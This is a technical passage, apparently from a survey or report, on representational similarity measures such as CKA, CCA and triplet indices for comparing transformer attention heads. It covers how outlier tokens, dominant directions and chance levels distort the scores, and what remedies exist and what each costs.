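Davari and colleagues consider this a weakness because the shift may have no effect on what the network does. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to $v$, the shift doesn't change that layer's output. This argument applies only partly to attention heads, because adding a very long vector to the residual stream causes layer normalisation to scale down everything else at that token, even if no later layer uses the vector's direction.

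### Tests on artificial data and image networks

Davari and colleagues first tested the effect on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional unit cube and another 10,000 from a second cube next to it, then moved the second cube in a random direction. Every point kept its position relative to the others in its cube, and the cubes stayed apart. Linear CKA between the original and the moved data quickly dropped below 0.2. The theorem's limit for this setting works out to about 0.11. CKA with an RBF kernel dropped too, except at the narrowest bandwidth they tried, 0.2 times the median distance. Using that bandwidth is a poor solution, because it gave the worst results of the three bandwidths in Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test.

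Their second test used the last hidden layer of a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with activations for 10,000 training images. They fitted linear boundaries that separated the ten classes with about 91% accuracy, then moved the activations of one class in a direction that crossed none of them. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell to near 0, although one linear classifier still classified both with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's activations also reduced CKA to low values, but only when they were moved relatively far. They made these shifts by hand and note that some of them may not occur in many applications. However, when they trained a network to have high CKA between all its layers while preserving its outputs, the trained network showed the same kind of shift, with a group of images from one class displaced from the rest.

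Outliers had already misled researchers who used CKA on image networks. In 2020, the study that introduced minibatch CKA found that very deep or wide networks contain long stretches of layers with almost identical representations, which show up as a bright block in a table of CKA scores. These layers seemed to be redundant. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the blocks to a small group of images. Most images had small projections on the first principal component of these layers, but a few had projections orders of magnitude above the median. When the researchers left out the 10% of images with the largest projections, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined of a 164-layer ResNet. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough.

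The dominant images shared simple features, which differed between training runs. One network responded strongly to blue backgrounds and another, with the same architecture, to white ones. In the first network, plain blue images produced even larger activations, while plain white images produced much smaller ones. The blocks were strongest with a linear kernel but also appeared with RBF and cosine kernels. Removing the dominant images eliminated the blocks in every case.

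Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) repeated the outlier test on more indices in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*. They compared a set of representations with a copy in which they had displaced 2% of the points by increasing amounts, using first 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions and then 10,000 CIFAR-10 representations from a vision transformer. CKA fell to near zero on both. SVCCA and PWCCA declined less, but still noticeably. Two indices based on shared nearest neighbours also fell to near zero, even though 98% of the points hadn't moved. They fell because they measured closeness by dot products, so an extremely long vector could become a "neighbour" of many other points at once.

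Soares and colleagues propose an alternative, the triplet similarity index (TSI), which uses only the order of distances. TSI is the share of token triplets $(i, j, k)$ for which the same token, $j$ or $k$, is closer to $i$ in both heads. Unrelated representations score about 0.5 and identical ones score 1. The related quadruplet similarity index (QSI) compares the distance between two tokens with the distance between two others. QSI detects some changes that TSI misses, such as a distant group of tokens shrinking without changing any token's order of neighbours.

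An outlier can only affect the triplets that contain it, however far away it is. If $u$ of $n$ tokens are unchanged, the TSI between a representation and its altered copy is at least

$$\frac{u(u-1)(u-2)}{n(n-1)(n-2)}$$

With 980 of 1,000 points unchanged, this is about 0.94, and the measured TSI stayed close to that value however far the other 20 points moved.

### Why transformers produce outliers

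Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with no useful information to move at a given token still has to attend to something. Many heads then attend to the first token or to a delimiter such as a full stop. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sinks in the models it examined include first tokens, punctuation, line breaks and words with little meaning, such as "the" and "of".

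The same tokens often have massive activations, which are extreme values in a few dimensions of the residual stream. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks (a block is the attention or feed-forward part of a layer) add the extreme values to the stream. The middle blocks typically add values two to three orders of magnitude smaller in those dimensions, so the extreme values persist until one or a few blocks near the end of the model cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the activations keep a stable direction once they have formed, and *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that their size stays similar through the middle of the model.

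These outlying tokens can dominate any comparison of residual streams. Suppose one token in every 100 has a norm 100 times the typical one, these tokens all point in the same direction, and the rest of the stream has a participation ratio of 20. The CKA between the streams at two layers then works out to about 0.999, even if everything else in them is unrelated.

### Outliers in the stream and in a head's output

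A token with a huge vector in the residual stream needn't have a large output from any particular head. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) measured value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B after the output projection, which puts them in the same units as the head output. In the paper's example, the start token had a much larger norm in the stream than other tokens through most of the layers. Its value vectors were much smaller than those of other tokens, on average over all heads and layers.

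When a head uses the start token as a sink, its output at the start token is small, because it can attend only to that token, whose value vector is small. Its output is also small at any later token where it attends mainly to the sink. Guo and colleagues call the head dormant at these tokens and active at tokens where it attends to something else and adds a substantial vector to the residual stream. If a head is dormant almost everywhere, the outliers in its activation matrix are the few tokens where it is active, which do not include the start token.

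Leaving out the first position therefore removes a major outlier from comparisons of accumulated streams but may hardly change comparisons between heads. But in four of the seven models that Sun and colleagues list, the last layer's attention block is among the blocks that cancel the massive activations. At least one head in that layer must then write very large values at the tokens with those activations, and if several do, that alone could make their CKA scores high.

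Whether a head is dormant also depends on the text. Head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B (both counted from zero) is active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia. On a mixture of the two, the code would produce all of the head's strongest outputs and account for most of its CKA with any other head. Attention weights alone are a poor test of dormancy, because a head can attend strongly to a sink and still produce a non-negligible output. For this reason, *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) also scores heads by their value vectors and outputs, and checks the result by setting the supposedly inactive heads to zero.

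### Finding the tokens behind a score

The simplest diagnostic is each token's share of the squared Gram norm. For a centred activation matrix with rows $x_i$ and $C = X^{\mathsf T}X$, the share of token $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j K_{ij}^2}{\sum_{j,k} K_{jk}^2} = \frac{x_i^{\mathsf T}\,C\,x_i}{\lVert C\rVert_F^2}$$

The shares add up to 1, and the second form needs no $n \times n$ matrix. In the example with 1,000 tokens, the average share is 0.001, but the token of norm 30 has a share of 0.90. The effective number of tokens, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, is about 1.2 in this example.

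The corresponding share for a pair of heads is

$$r_i = \frac{x_i^{\mathsf T}\,(X^{\mathsf T}Y)\,y_i}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F^2}$$

which can be negative for some tokens. Both kinds of share are necessary. When two unrelated heads have a long output at the same token, that token accounts for over 99% of the numerator. When only one of two identical heads has a displaced token, that token accounts for about 2% of the numerator, so $r_i$ gives little warning, although $s_i$ in the altered head is again about 0.90.

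A practical check on a pair of heads could go as follows:

1. Compute $s_i$ for both heads and $r_i$ for the pair, and read the 20 or so tokens with the largest values in their context. A list of first tokens and full stops means something different from a list of names.
2. Remove the 0.1% of tokens with the largest $s_i$ in either head, subtract the column means again, and recompute the score. Repeat with 1%.
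3. Remove equally many tokens at random, several times, to see how much the score changes anyway.
4. Repeat the check on separate documents, to learn whether the same kinds of tokens dominate again.

Removing token $i$ and centring again turns $X^{\mathsf T}Y$ into $X^{\mathsf T}Y - \frac{n}{n-1}x_i y_i^{\mathsf T}$, so a program can find the effect of each token with little computation and without reprocessing the text.

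### What each remedy costs

Changing the index is one way to limit the influence of a single token. The table gives the calculated values of five indices for the example with an outlier of size 30.

| Index | Unrelated heads, before and after adding a shared long output | Identical heads, before and after moving one output |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.02, 0.85 | 1, 0.23 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.00, 0.00 | 1, 0.60 |
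| Normalised Bures similarity | 0.12, 0.53 | 1, 0.73 |
| CCA, mean square | 0.02, 0.06 | 1, 0.95 |
| TSI | 0.50, 0.50 | 1, at least 0.997 |

Debiased CKA does well on the unrelated heads because its estimator leaves out the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where a single outlier has most of its weight. But if two tokens have the same long output, they also produce a large entry off the diagonal, and the debiased score jumps to about 0.88. Since sinks and trigger words recur, repeated outliers are probably more common than single ones. Nguyen and colleagues used this estimator, and their CKA tables still had blocks.

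CCA weights every direction equally, so one token can strongly affect only one of the 20 correlations, but CCA needs many tokens per dimension. SVCCA can lose this protection because it first drops low-variance directions. A shared token of norm 320 would account for over 99% of each head's variance, so SVCCA would keep only that token's direction and give a score near 1.

Rescaling the outputs is another option. Shortening every output longer than the 99th percentile to that length returns the two CKA scores in the example to about 0.02 and 0.997. But if a head is active at only 0.5% of tokens, the 99th percentile is the length of a dormant output, so this clipping erases nearly everything the head does. Scaling every output to unit length is also possible, but it inflates the dormant outputs.

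Rank-based indices have the same problem with dormant heads. Suppose two heads write a fixed vector at the same 2% of tokens, and only tiny, unrelated noise elsewhere. Their CKA is close to 1, but their TSI is only about 0.52, because about 94% of triplets contain no active token and the order of distances in those triplets is noise. Computation is less of a problem, because Soares and colleagues show that a random sample of triplets is enough and that the required number doesn't depend on the number of tokens. By their formula, about 65,000 triplets would estimate the TSI of all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small to within 0.01, with 95% confidence for all pairs together.

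### When the outlier is the head's function

The outlying tokens may be the reason the head exists, yet all of these remedies treat them as a nuisance. Guo and colleagues trained a small transformer on an artificial task. After any of three "trigger" characters, the model had to copy the character before the trigger, and everywhere else it had to predict the next character from the current one. The attention head was active only at the triggers. When Guo and colleagues set its output to zero, the model's loss on copying became worse than random guessing, while its loss on the rest of the task didn't change. Excluding the triggers from a comparison of two such heads would exclude the only tokens at which the heads are active.

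The evidence from large models is more mixed. Head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B affects the loss on code, where its strong outputs occur, so those outputs are not an artefact. The dominant images that Nguyen and colleagues found also reflected real properties of the data, but when training penalised any first principal component that explained more than 20% of a layer's variance, the blocks disappeared and accuracy didn't fall. Sun and colleagues also report suppressing massive activations without harming language modelling. It therefore seems reasonable to treat sink tokens in the residual stream as a nuisance when comparing layers, but to keep a head's own active tokens unless there is evidence against them.

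Even when the outlying tokens are kept, a single score mixes together whether two heads are active at the same tokens and whether they write corresponding things there. Suppose two heads are active at the same 200 of 10,000 tokens. At each active token, both heads write a fixed vector plus an equally large part that varies over 20 dimensions and is unrelated between the heads. Their calculated CKA is about 0.87 over all tokens but about 0.09 over the 200 active tokens, close to what chance would give. Reporting both scores, along with how far the two sets of active tokens overlap, would show that these heads respond to the same tokens but write mostly different information.

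## How dominant directions set the score

Even without outlier tokens, two heads can have a CKA close to 1 if both write the same signal along one high-variance direction. When both heads share a component equally, linear CKA weights it by the square of its variance, whereas CCA gives the same weight to every direction it retains.

### A shared direction with 80% of the variance

In this worked calculation, two heads each write 20 uncorrelated signals along 20 directions. The strongest signal is the same in both heads and has 80% of each head's variance. The other 19 split the remaining 20% equally, and those of one head are unrelated to those of the other. If each head's total variance is 1, each weak direction has a variance of $0.2/19 \approx 0.0105$. With enough tokens to make chance correlations negligible,

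$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 19\times(0.2/19)^2} = \frac{0.64}{0.6421} \approx 0.997$$

The strong direction has 76 times the variance of a weak one, so CKA gives it almost 5,800 times as much weight. The table compares the other indices and includes the opposite case, in which the heads share all 19 weak signals but not the strong one.

| Index | Heads share only the strong signal | Heads share only the 19 weak signals |
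|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| Normalised Bures similarity | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Linear regression | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| PWCCA | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Mean CCA | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| SVCCA, keeping 80% of variance | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | 0.05 | 0.95 |

(The PWCCA figures assume that every direction spreads over the columns of the activation matrix in the same way.)

The better summary depends on which signals later layers use. A CCA of 0.05 badly understates how alike the heads are if those layers mostly use the strong signal, while a CKA of 0.997 overstates it just as badly if they use the weak signals.

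The shared direction can have this effect with much less than 80% of the variance. With 50%, CKA is still 0.95. With 20%, CKA is 0.54, or 0.80 if the rest of the variance is spread over 63 directions, as a 64-dimensional head allows. Bures similarity is 0.20 in both 20% cases. Nguyen and colleagues point out that as the first component's share of the variance approaches 1 in both tables, linear CKA approaches the squared cosine between the two first components. The comparison then uses only one number per token from each head.

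### The threshold in SVCCA

SVCCA gives 1.00 or 0.05 for the same two heads because the variance threshold decides how many weak directions enter the average. Keeping 80% of the variance retains one direction and gives 1.00. Keeping 85% retains six and gives 0.17, and keeping 90% retains eleven and gives 0.09. A small change in the strong direction's share of the variance can also change the score sharply when that share is near the threshold. If the share were 79.9%, an 80% threshold would keep a second direction and the score would drop from 1.00 to 0.50.

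Other cut-offs give different scores. An 80% threshold on the unsquared singular values keeps 15 directions and gives a score of 0.07. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) keeps the top ten components of each table, which would give 0.10 here. No single cut-off is right for every head, so it is better to plot the SVCCA score against the number of directions kept. A curve that starts near 1 and falls steadily means the heads share their strongest directions and little else.

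### Deleting principal components from BERT

The calculation leaves open whether weak directions matter to a real model. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this on whole layers of BERT base, which have 768 dimensions. They deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and compared what was left with the original. To measure the information lost, they trained a linear classifier to recognise the sentiment of a sentence from the remaining components. They counted a distance as detectable once it exceeded the distance between copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. For the last layer, the results were:

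| Index | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The classifier scored 80% with all 768 components, and guessing would score 50%. CKA showed no unusual change until only about 23 components remained, and by then the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

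The reason is again the squared variances. The CKA between a table and a copy that keeps only its first $k$ components works out to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

and Bures similarity is the same expression without the squares on the variances. In the two-head example, deleting all 19 weak directions from one head leaves a CKA of 0.998 with the original and a Bures similarity of 0.89.

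PWCCA looks best on this test but failed another, in which Ding and colleagues compared copies of BERT trained from different seeds. PWCCA put layer 7 of one copy further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own copy. CKA put the two layer 7s closer together than layers 4 and 7, or 7 and 10, of a single copy. Procrustes distance did the same only for layers of a single copy that were four or five apart. Ding and colleagues suggest that weak components differ between training runs largely because of noise, and that the CCA family gives this noise too much weight.

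Some differences between seeds do affect behaviour, though, so they also ran a more quantitative test. They took the most accurate model in each collection as a reference and checked whether models that a given index placed further from it also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for the language models.

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
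|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Question-answer matching | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Layer and pretraining seed | Sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs on which a word-overlap shortcut fails | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
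| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

CKA does best when the layers differ, but other indices do better when the difference lies in weak components. Procrustes distance ranks first or second in every row, which is why Ding and colleagues recommend it. But its average over the language tests is only 0.580, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA, and no index predicts much in the last two rows. These results are for whole layers, and single heads could behave differently. They are still a good reason to compute Bures similarity, which ranks pairs in the same order as Procrustes distance does when the tables have unit norm.

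### Replacing components with noise

In the study that rescales CKA as an angle, Cloos and colleagues derived how much each component contributes to a score. They replaced a table's values along its $k$-th principal component with random noise of the same variance, and compared the altered table with the original:

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{NBS} \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

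The formulas closely matched measured scores on five sets of electrode recordings from monkeys' brains. For one head in the worked example, they give a CKA of 0.003 and a Bures similarity of 0.20 when noise replaces the strong signal. When noise replaces one weak signal, CKA is 0.9998 and Bures similarity is 0.99. Converting the Bures similarity to a rescaled angle lowers the 0.99 to 0.91, because the arccosine is steep near 1. The conversion makes small differences easier to see but doesn't change the ranking of pairs.

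Cloos and colleagues then asked what a high score guarantees. They started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to a recording, until the score was close to 1. As they did this, they tested whether a linear classifier could read the experiment's task variables from the noise. One variable was whether the monkey had to attend to the colour or the motion of some dots. For recordings from the frontal eye field, an area involved in eye movements, noise adjusted to maximise CKA never encoded this variable as well as the recording did, even with CKA near 1. In a second dataset, the score at which the classifier recovered 90% of the information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the index.

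The adjusted noise picked up the recording's principal components in order of variance. With CKA, the weak components appeared only at very high scores, while with the angular Procrustes score they appeared at much lower scores. Random Gaussian data with the same variances as the recording gave nearly the same curves, so the variances alone largely determine which components the noise must capture to reach a given score. In one of the recordings, Cloos and colleagues found that a high angular Procrustes score implied a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

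These are constructed cases in brain data. They show that CKA can be high even when task information is missing, but not how often this happens between trained heads, which may well share weak signals too.

### What the dominant direction may be

In the residual stream, a single direction often holds most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models, including 97% in GPT-2 and 70% in Gemma-2-9B. They trace this to the massive activations that some tokens have in a few coordinates. Leaving out the first position helps in some models but not in others. It reduced the share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

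Delisle and Tan studied sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activations from a small number of learned features. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. A CKA score between two streams with such a dominant first component can similarly hide differences in the remaining components.

In other measurements, the variance is less concentrated. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest single coordinate accounted for about 9% of the variance on average, and the top five for about 19%. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that models with large activations in their middle layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, needed only one or two components there to explain 50% to 90% of the variance, while Llama-3-8B and others needed hundreds. The choice of tokens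 could explain part of the disagreement, since the first position matters so much in Llama.

Earlier work had found the same problem with cosine similarity. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) compared tokens within BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, and found that one to five coordinates, which they call rogue dimensions, dominated the cosine in the later layers. In the second-to-last layer of BERT, deleting one coordinate changed the cosines so much that the new values explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. The rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position. Setting them to zero in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet had almost no effect on the model's predictions, so their variance was a poor guide to their importance. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that such coordinates inflated the cosine between negation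 directions from different languages in two Gemma 3 models, and set them to zero before making comparisons.

None of these studies measured the outputs of single heads. A head takes the normalised stream as its input. Sun and colleagues found that normalisation turns the extreme tokens into nearly constant vectors, so the stream's dominant direction doesn't necessarily dominate the head's output. But a head could acquire its own dominant direction in at least four ways.

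A dominant direction can arise when a head's attention to a sink token varies. Suppose a head puts weight $a$ on a sink whose projected value vector is $v$, and the rest on tokens whose projected values average $m$. Its expected output is $av + (1-a)m$, which moves along the direction $m - v$ as $a$ changes from token to token. Two heads whose sink weights rise and fall together share this variation, even if they gather unrelated information from the other tokens.

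Position in the text may also produce a dominant direction. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) ranked heads by how far their outputs depart from an average prediction, and found some that track position. Position can also affect the size of an output. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) gave Llama-2-7B random tokens and found that, after the first layer averaged its value vectors, the variance was highest at the first position and dropped sharply afterwards. Averaging explains the drop, because the mean of 100 independent value vectors has a tenth of the variance of the mean of ten.

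A head's output may also depend mainly on the identity of the current token. Adler and colleagues replaced attention heads early in training with averages for pairs of token types, and the loss on real text didn't change. Later in training, the losses with and without the replacement diverged. Because a few very common tokens make up much of any text, a head that treats them differently from rarer tokens could easily have a dominant direction that tracks word frequency. This is a conjecture, but Timkey and van Schijndel cite earlier evidence that frequency biases the cosine between word embeddings.

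The output weights may amplify a few dimensions of the residual stream. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) reports bands in output-projection weights that suggest attention layers write preferentially to certain dimensions. Any signal a head writes to those dimensions gains variance and therefore has more influence on CKA.

### The variance spectrum of each head

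Heads in the same layer probably differ in how concentrated their outputs are, so one spectrum per layer isn't enough. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) measured the stable rank of attention patterns in GPT-2, a count of their effective directions. In a typical layer, the highest stable rank of any head was about four times the lowest. These figures describe attention patterns rather than outputs, but a head's output is its pattern multiplied by its value vectors, so similar differences in the outputs would be unsurprising.

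Measured dimensionality also depends on the summary statistic. In their study of attention outputs, Wang and colleagues used the effective rank, which is based on the entropy of the unsquared singular values. They found effective ranks of about 90% of the full width for residual streams, which seems to contradict a first component with 97% of the variance. The gap arises partly because they excluded tokens with extreme norms and partly because the effective rank is less sensitive to a dominant direction. For each head in the worked example, the effective rank is 14 out of 20, while the participation ratio is 1.6. The participation ratio is the better one to report alongside CKA because both square the variances.

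For every pair of heads with a notable score, it is worth reporting:

1. The share of variance in each head's first component, the number of components that hold 90% of its variance, and its participation ratio.
2. The share of CKA's numerator that comes from the two first components. In the worked example this is 100%.
3. The correlation of the first component's token values with position, log word frequency, the head's attention to the sink, and whether the token is punctuation.
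4. The five coordinates of the residual stream with the most variance, and their share of the total.

### Removing, standardising and whitening

The most direct remedy is to remove the top component and recompute the score, which drops from 0.997 to about 0 in the worked example. However, removing each head's own top component can remove different signals from the two heads. If a shared signal is the strongest in one head and the second strongest in the other, this deletes it only from the first, and the score falls sharply even though both heads write that signal. A safer method scales the token values $u$ of one dominant component to unit length and subtracts that signal from both heads, replacing $X$ with $X - uu^{\mathsf T}X$ and $Y$ with $Y - uu^{\mathsf T}Y$.

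Removal also requires choosing how many components to drop. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, following a published rule of thumb, and checked whether cosines between words then agreed better with human similarity ratings. This generally helped, but not in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing only one component worked better for RoBERTa, and no number helped significantly in the final layer of GPT-2. The dominant component may also be the head's main function, so discarding it can be as misleading as letting it dominate the score. Delisle and Tan avoid this by training their autoencoders without the first component and adding it back to the output. The equivalent for two heads is to report the similarity of their dominant components separately from the similarity of everything else.

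Standardising, which divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation, was the most successful remedy in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests. It improved agreement with human ratings in all but the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean, which CKA already does, wasn't enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. But standardising only works when the dominant direction lies along a few coordinates. In the worked example, it reduces CKA to 0.05 if each of the 20 directions has its own coordinate, but hardly changes CKA if the strong signal spreads evenly over all the coordinates, because their variances are already similar. Standardising also makes the score depend on the axes, which is a problem for heads from separately trained models, and it scales up coordinates that contain little except noise.

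Whitening gives every direction equal variance, whatever the axes, and turns linear CKA into CCA with squared correlations (when both heads have the same rank). It also amplifies noise. Suppose two 64-dimensional heads share ten strong signals exactly, and their other 54 directions contain unrelated noise that makes up 0.1% of the variance in total. CKA and Bures similarity are both above 0.99, but after whitening the score is $10/64 \approx 0.16$. The ridge penalty $\kappa$ is a compromise between CKA and CCA, but the score depends heavily on its value. In the example with 80% of the variance in one direction, the score is 0.82 with $\kappa = 0.1$ and 0.16 with $\kappa = 0.01$.

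A gentler option is to clip extreme values. *Latent Performance Profiling* limits the five highest-variance coordinates to three standard deviations from the mean. This reduces the effect of rare spikes but does not change a dominant signal that switches between two values equally often, because such a signal never goes beyond one standard deviation from the mean.

Every remedy changes what the score measures, so a report should keep the original score and add a second index with different weights. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) reports both CKA and a correlation-based similarity analysis for brain scans. The two had a correlation of 0.91 across brain areas, but CKA gave higher scores to a higher-level visual area and lower scores to early visual areas. The paper's explanation is that CKA is sensitive to dominant components. Its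 CKA scores came from the unbiased estimator, which doesn't correct for the weighting by variance.

For attention heads, it is useful to compute both linear CKA and mean squared CCA, provided there are many tokens per dimension. High CKA with low CCA suggests that the heads share a few strong signals, which the spectrum and correlations with position or frequency can help identify. Low CKA with high CCA suggests that the heads differ in a strong signal but share many weak ones, which a search based on CKA alone would miss.

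## How high a score must be to mean something

Linear CKA and most of the related indices give a positive score even to two heads that have nothing in common, because random products don't cancel exactly in a finite sample. This chance score depends on the index, the number of tokens and the heads themselves, so a CKA of 0.1 can be due to chance in one study and clear evidence of a relationship in another.

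### The score of two unrelated heads

Suppose two heads have independent outputs, each spread equally over $d$ directions with variance 1. Each entry of $X^{\mathsf T}Y$ is then a sum over tokens of products that average zero. The sum itself is rarely zero, and its expected square is $n-1$ for $n$ tokens. With $d^2$ entries, the expected numerator of CKA is $(n-1)d^2$. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove the same result for covariances. For normally distributed outputs, the expected value of $\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2$ is $(n-1)\,d\,(n+d)$, so

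$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{(n-1)\,d^2}{(n-1)\,d\,(n+d)} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 64 dimensions and 500 tokens, this is $64/564 \approx 0.11$. With 10,000 tokens it is 0.006.

The $d$ in this formula is not the width of the residual stream. Head outputs in GPT-2 small have 768 columns, and putting 768 into the formula would give 0.61 at 500 tokens, which is far too high. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for any two activation matrices. If we shuffle the rows of one matrix in every possible order and average the resulting scores, the average is

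$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)\,\mathrm{PR}(Y)}}{n-1}$$

where PR is the participation ratio, computed on the sample. A head output has rank 64 at most, so its participation ratio is at most 64 and its chance score at 500 tokens is at most 0.13. It is often much lower. Two heads that each have 80% of their variance in one of 20 directions have participation ratios of 1.6, and their chance score is 0.003.

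CCA's chance score depends on the rank, so concentrated variance doesn't lower it. The table gives approximate calculated values for two unrelated heads with 64 equally strong directions.

| Index | 500 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.11 | 0.006 |
| Debiased CKA | 0 | 0 |
| CCA, mean square | 0.13 | 0.006 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| PWCCA | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| SVCCA, ten directions kept | 0.12 | 0.03 |
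| Normalised Bures similarity | 0.30 | 0.07 |

PWCCA has the same chance level as mean CCA because its weights are unrelated to the correlations when the heads are independent. SVCCA's chance level depends on how many directions it keeps, so it differs between heads when a variance threshold keeps five directions in one and fifty in another. The largest of the 64 canonical correlations has an even higher chance level, about 0.67 for unrelated heads at 500 tokens.

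Gröger and colleagues measured chance levels on random data with up to 2,048 dimensions. PWCCA approached its maximum once there were as many dimensions as examples. SVCCA hardly changed as the number of dimensions grew, because they kept a fixed number of directions. Mean CCA peaked when the numbers of dimensions and examples were equal, then fell. The fall is odd because CCA finds only perfect correlations beyond that point, but code that divides by the number of columns instead of the rank would produce it.

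Chance also raises the score of heads that really are similar. If the CKA would be $s$ with unlimited tokens, then for equally strong directions the calculated score on a sample is about

$$s + (1-s)\,\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 500 tokens, a true CKA of 0.25 is measured as 0.34, and scores range from 0.11 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1.

### Calibrating a score by permutation

A permutation null estimates the chance level from the data, for any index and without a formula. The procedure of Gröger and colleagues has five steps:

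1. Compute the observed score $s_{\text{obs}}$ between $X$ and $Y$.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$ at random, so that each token's output in one head is paired with some other token's output in the other. Compute the score again. Do this $K$ times, with $K$ at least 200.
3. Put the observed score and the $K$ shuffled scores in order. For a significance level $\alpha$, the threshold $\tau$ is the score at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$ from the bottom. With $K = 200$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, it is the 191st of 201.
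4. Compute the p-value, $p = (1 + b)/(K+1)$, where $b$ is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the observed one.
5. Rescale the observed score:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

The rescaled score is 0 for anything at or below the threshold and 1 for a perfect match. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the observed score is about 0.335 and the threshold is 0.118, so the rescaled score is $0.217/0.882 \approx 0.25$.

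Converting CKA to an angle changes the rescaled score but not the p-value, which depends only on the order of the scores. If the rows are exchangeable, meaning that every pairing is equally likely when the heads are unrelated, then unrelated heads get a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. In simulations on independent data, the false-positive rate stayed within that limit.

Pairs of heads reach a small p-value very easily. In the main application of the method, which compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images, the similarity was significant at the 5% level for all 204 pairs of models. With 10,000 tokens, the threshold for two 64-dimensional heads is only about 0.007, and nearly every pair of heads in a trained model will probably exceed it. The size of the rescaled score is more informative than the p-value, but both are worth reporting.

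### Debiased CKA

Debiased CKA removes the chance level with a formula instead of shuffles. Under random pairing, its mean is exactly 0, and Shi and colleagues also give its variance, which is $2/(n(n-3))$ for $n$ tokens. The standard deviation is therefore 0.0028 at 500 tokens and 0.00014 at 10,000, regardless of the two heads' dimensions.

The correction matters most when there are more columns than rows. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) examines such a case, comparing brain recordings with layers of artificial networks. Standard CKA made the recordings look about equally similar to many different layers, and debiased CKA showed that they were not. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to language-model representations raised their standard CKA but not their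 debiased CKA, even though noise destroys shared structure. Standard CKA can rise in this way because noise spreads the variance over more directions, which increases the participation ratio and therefore the chance level.

Gröger and colleagues found that their calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA, both for unrelated data and data with a shared signal. The debiased score is therefore the better choice for comparing a single pair of heads with linear CKA, because it takes less computation. Permutation is still necessary for indices such as CCA and Bures similarity.

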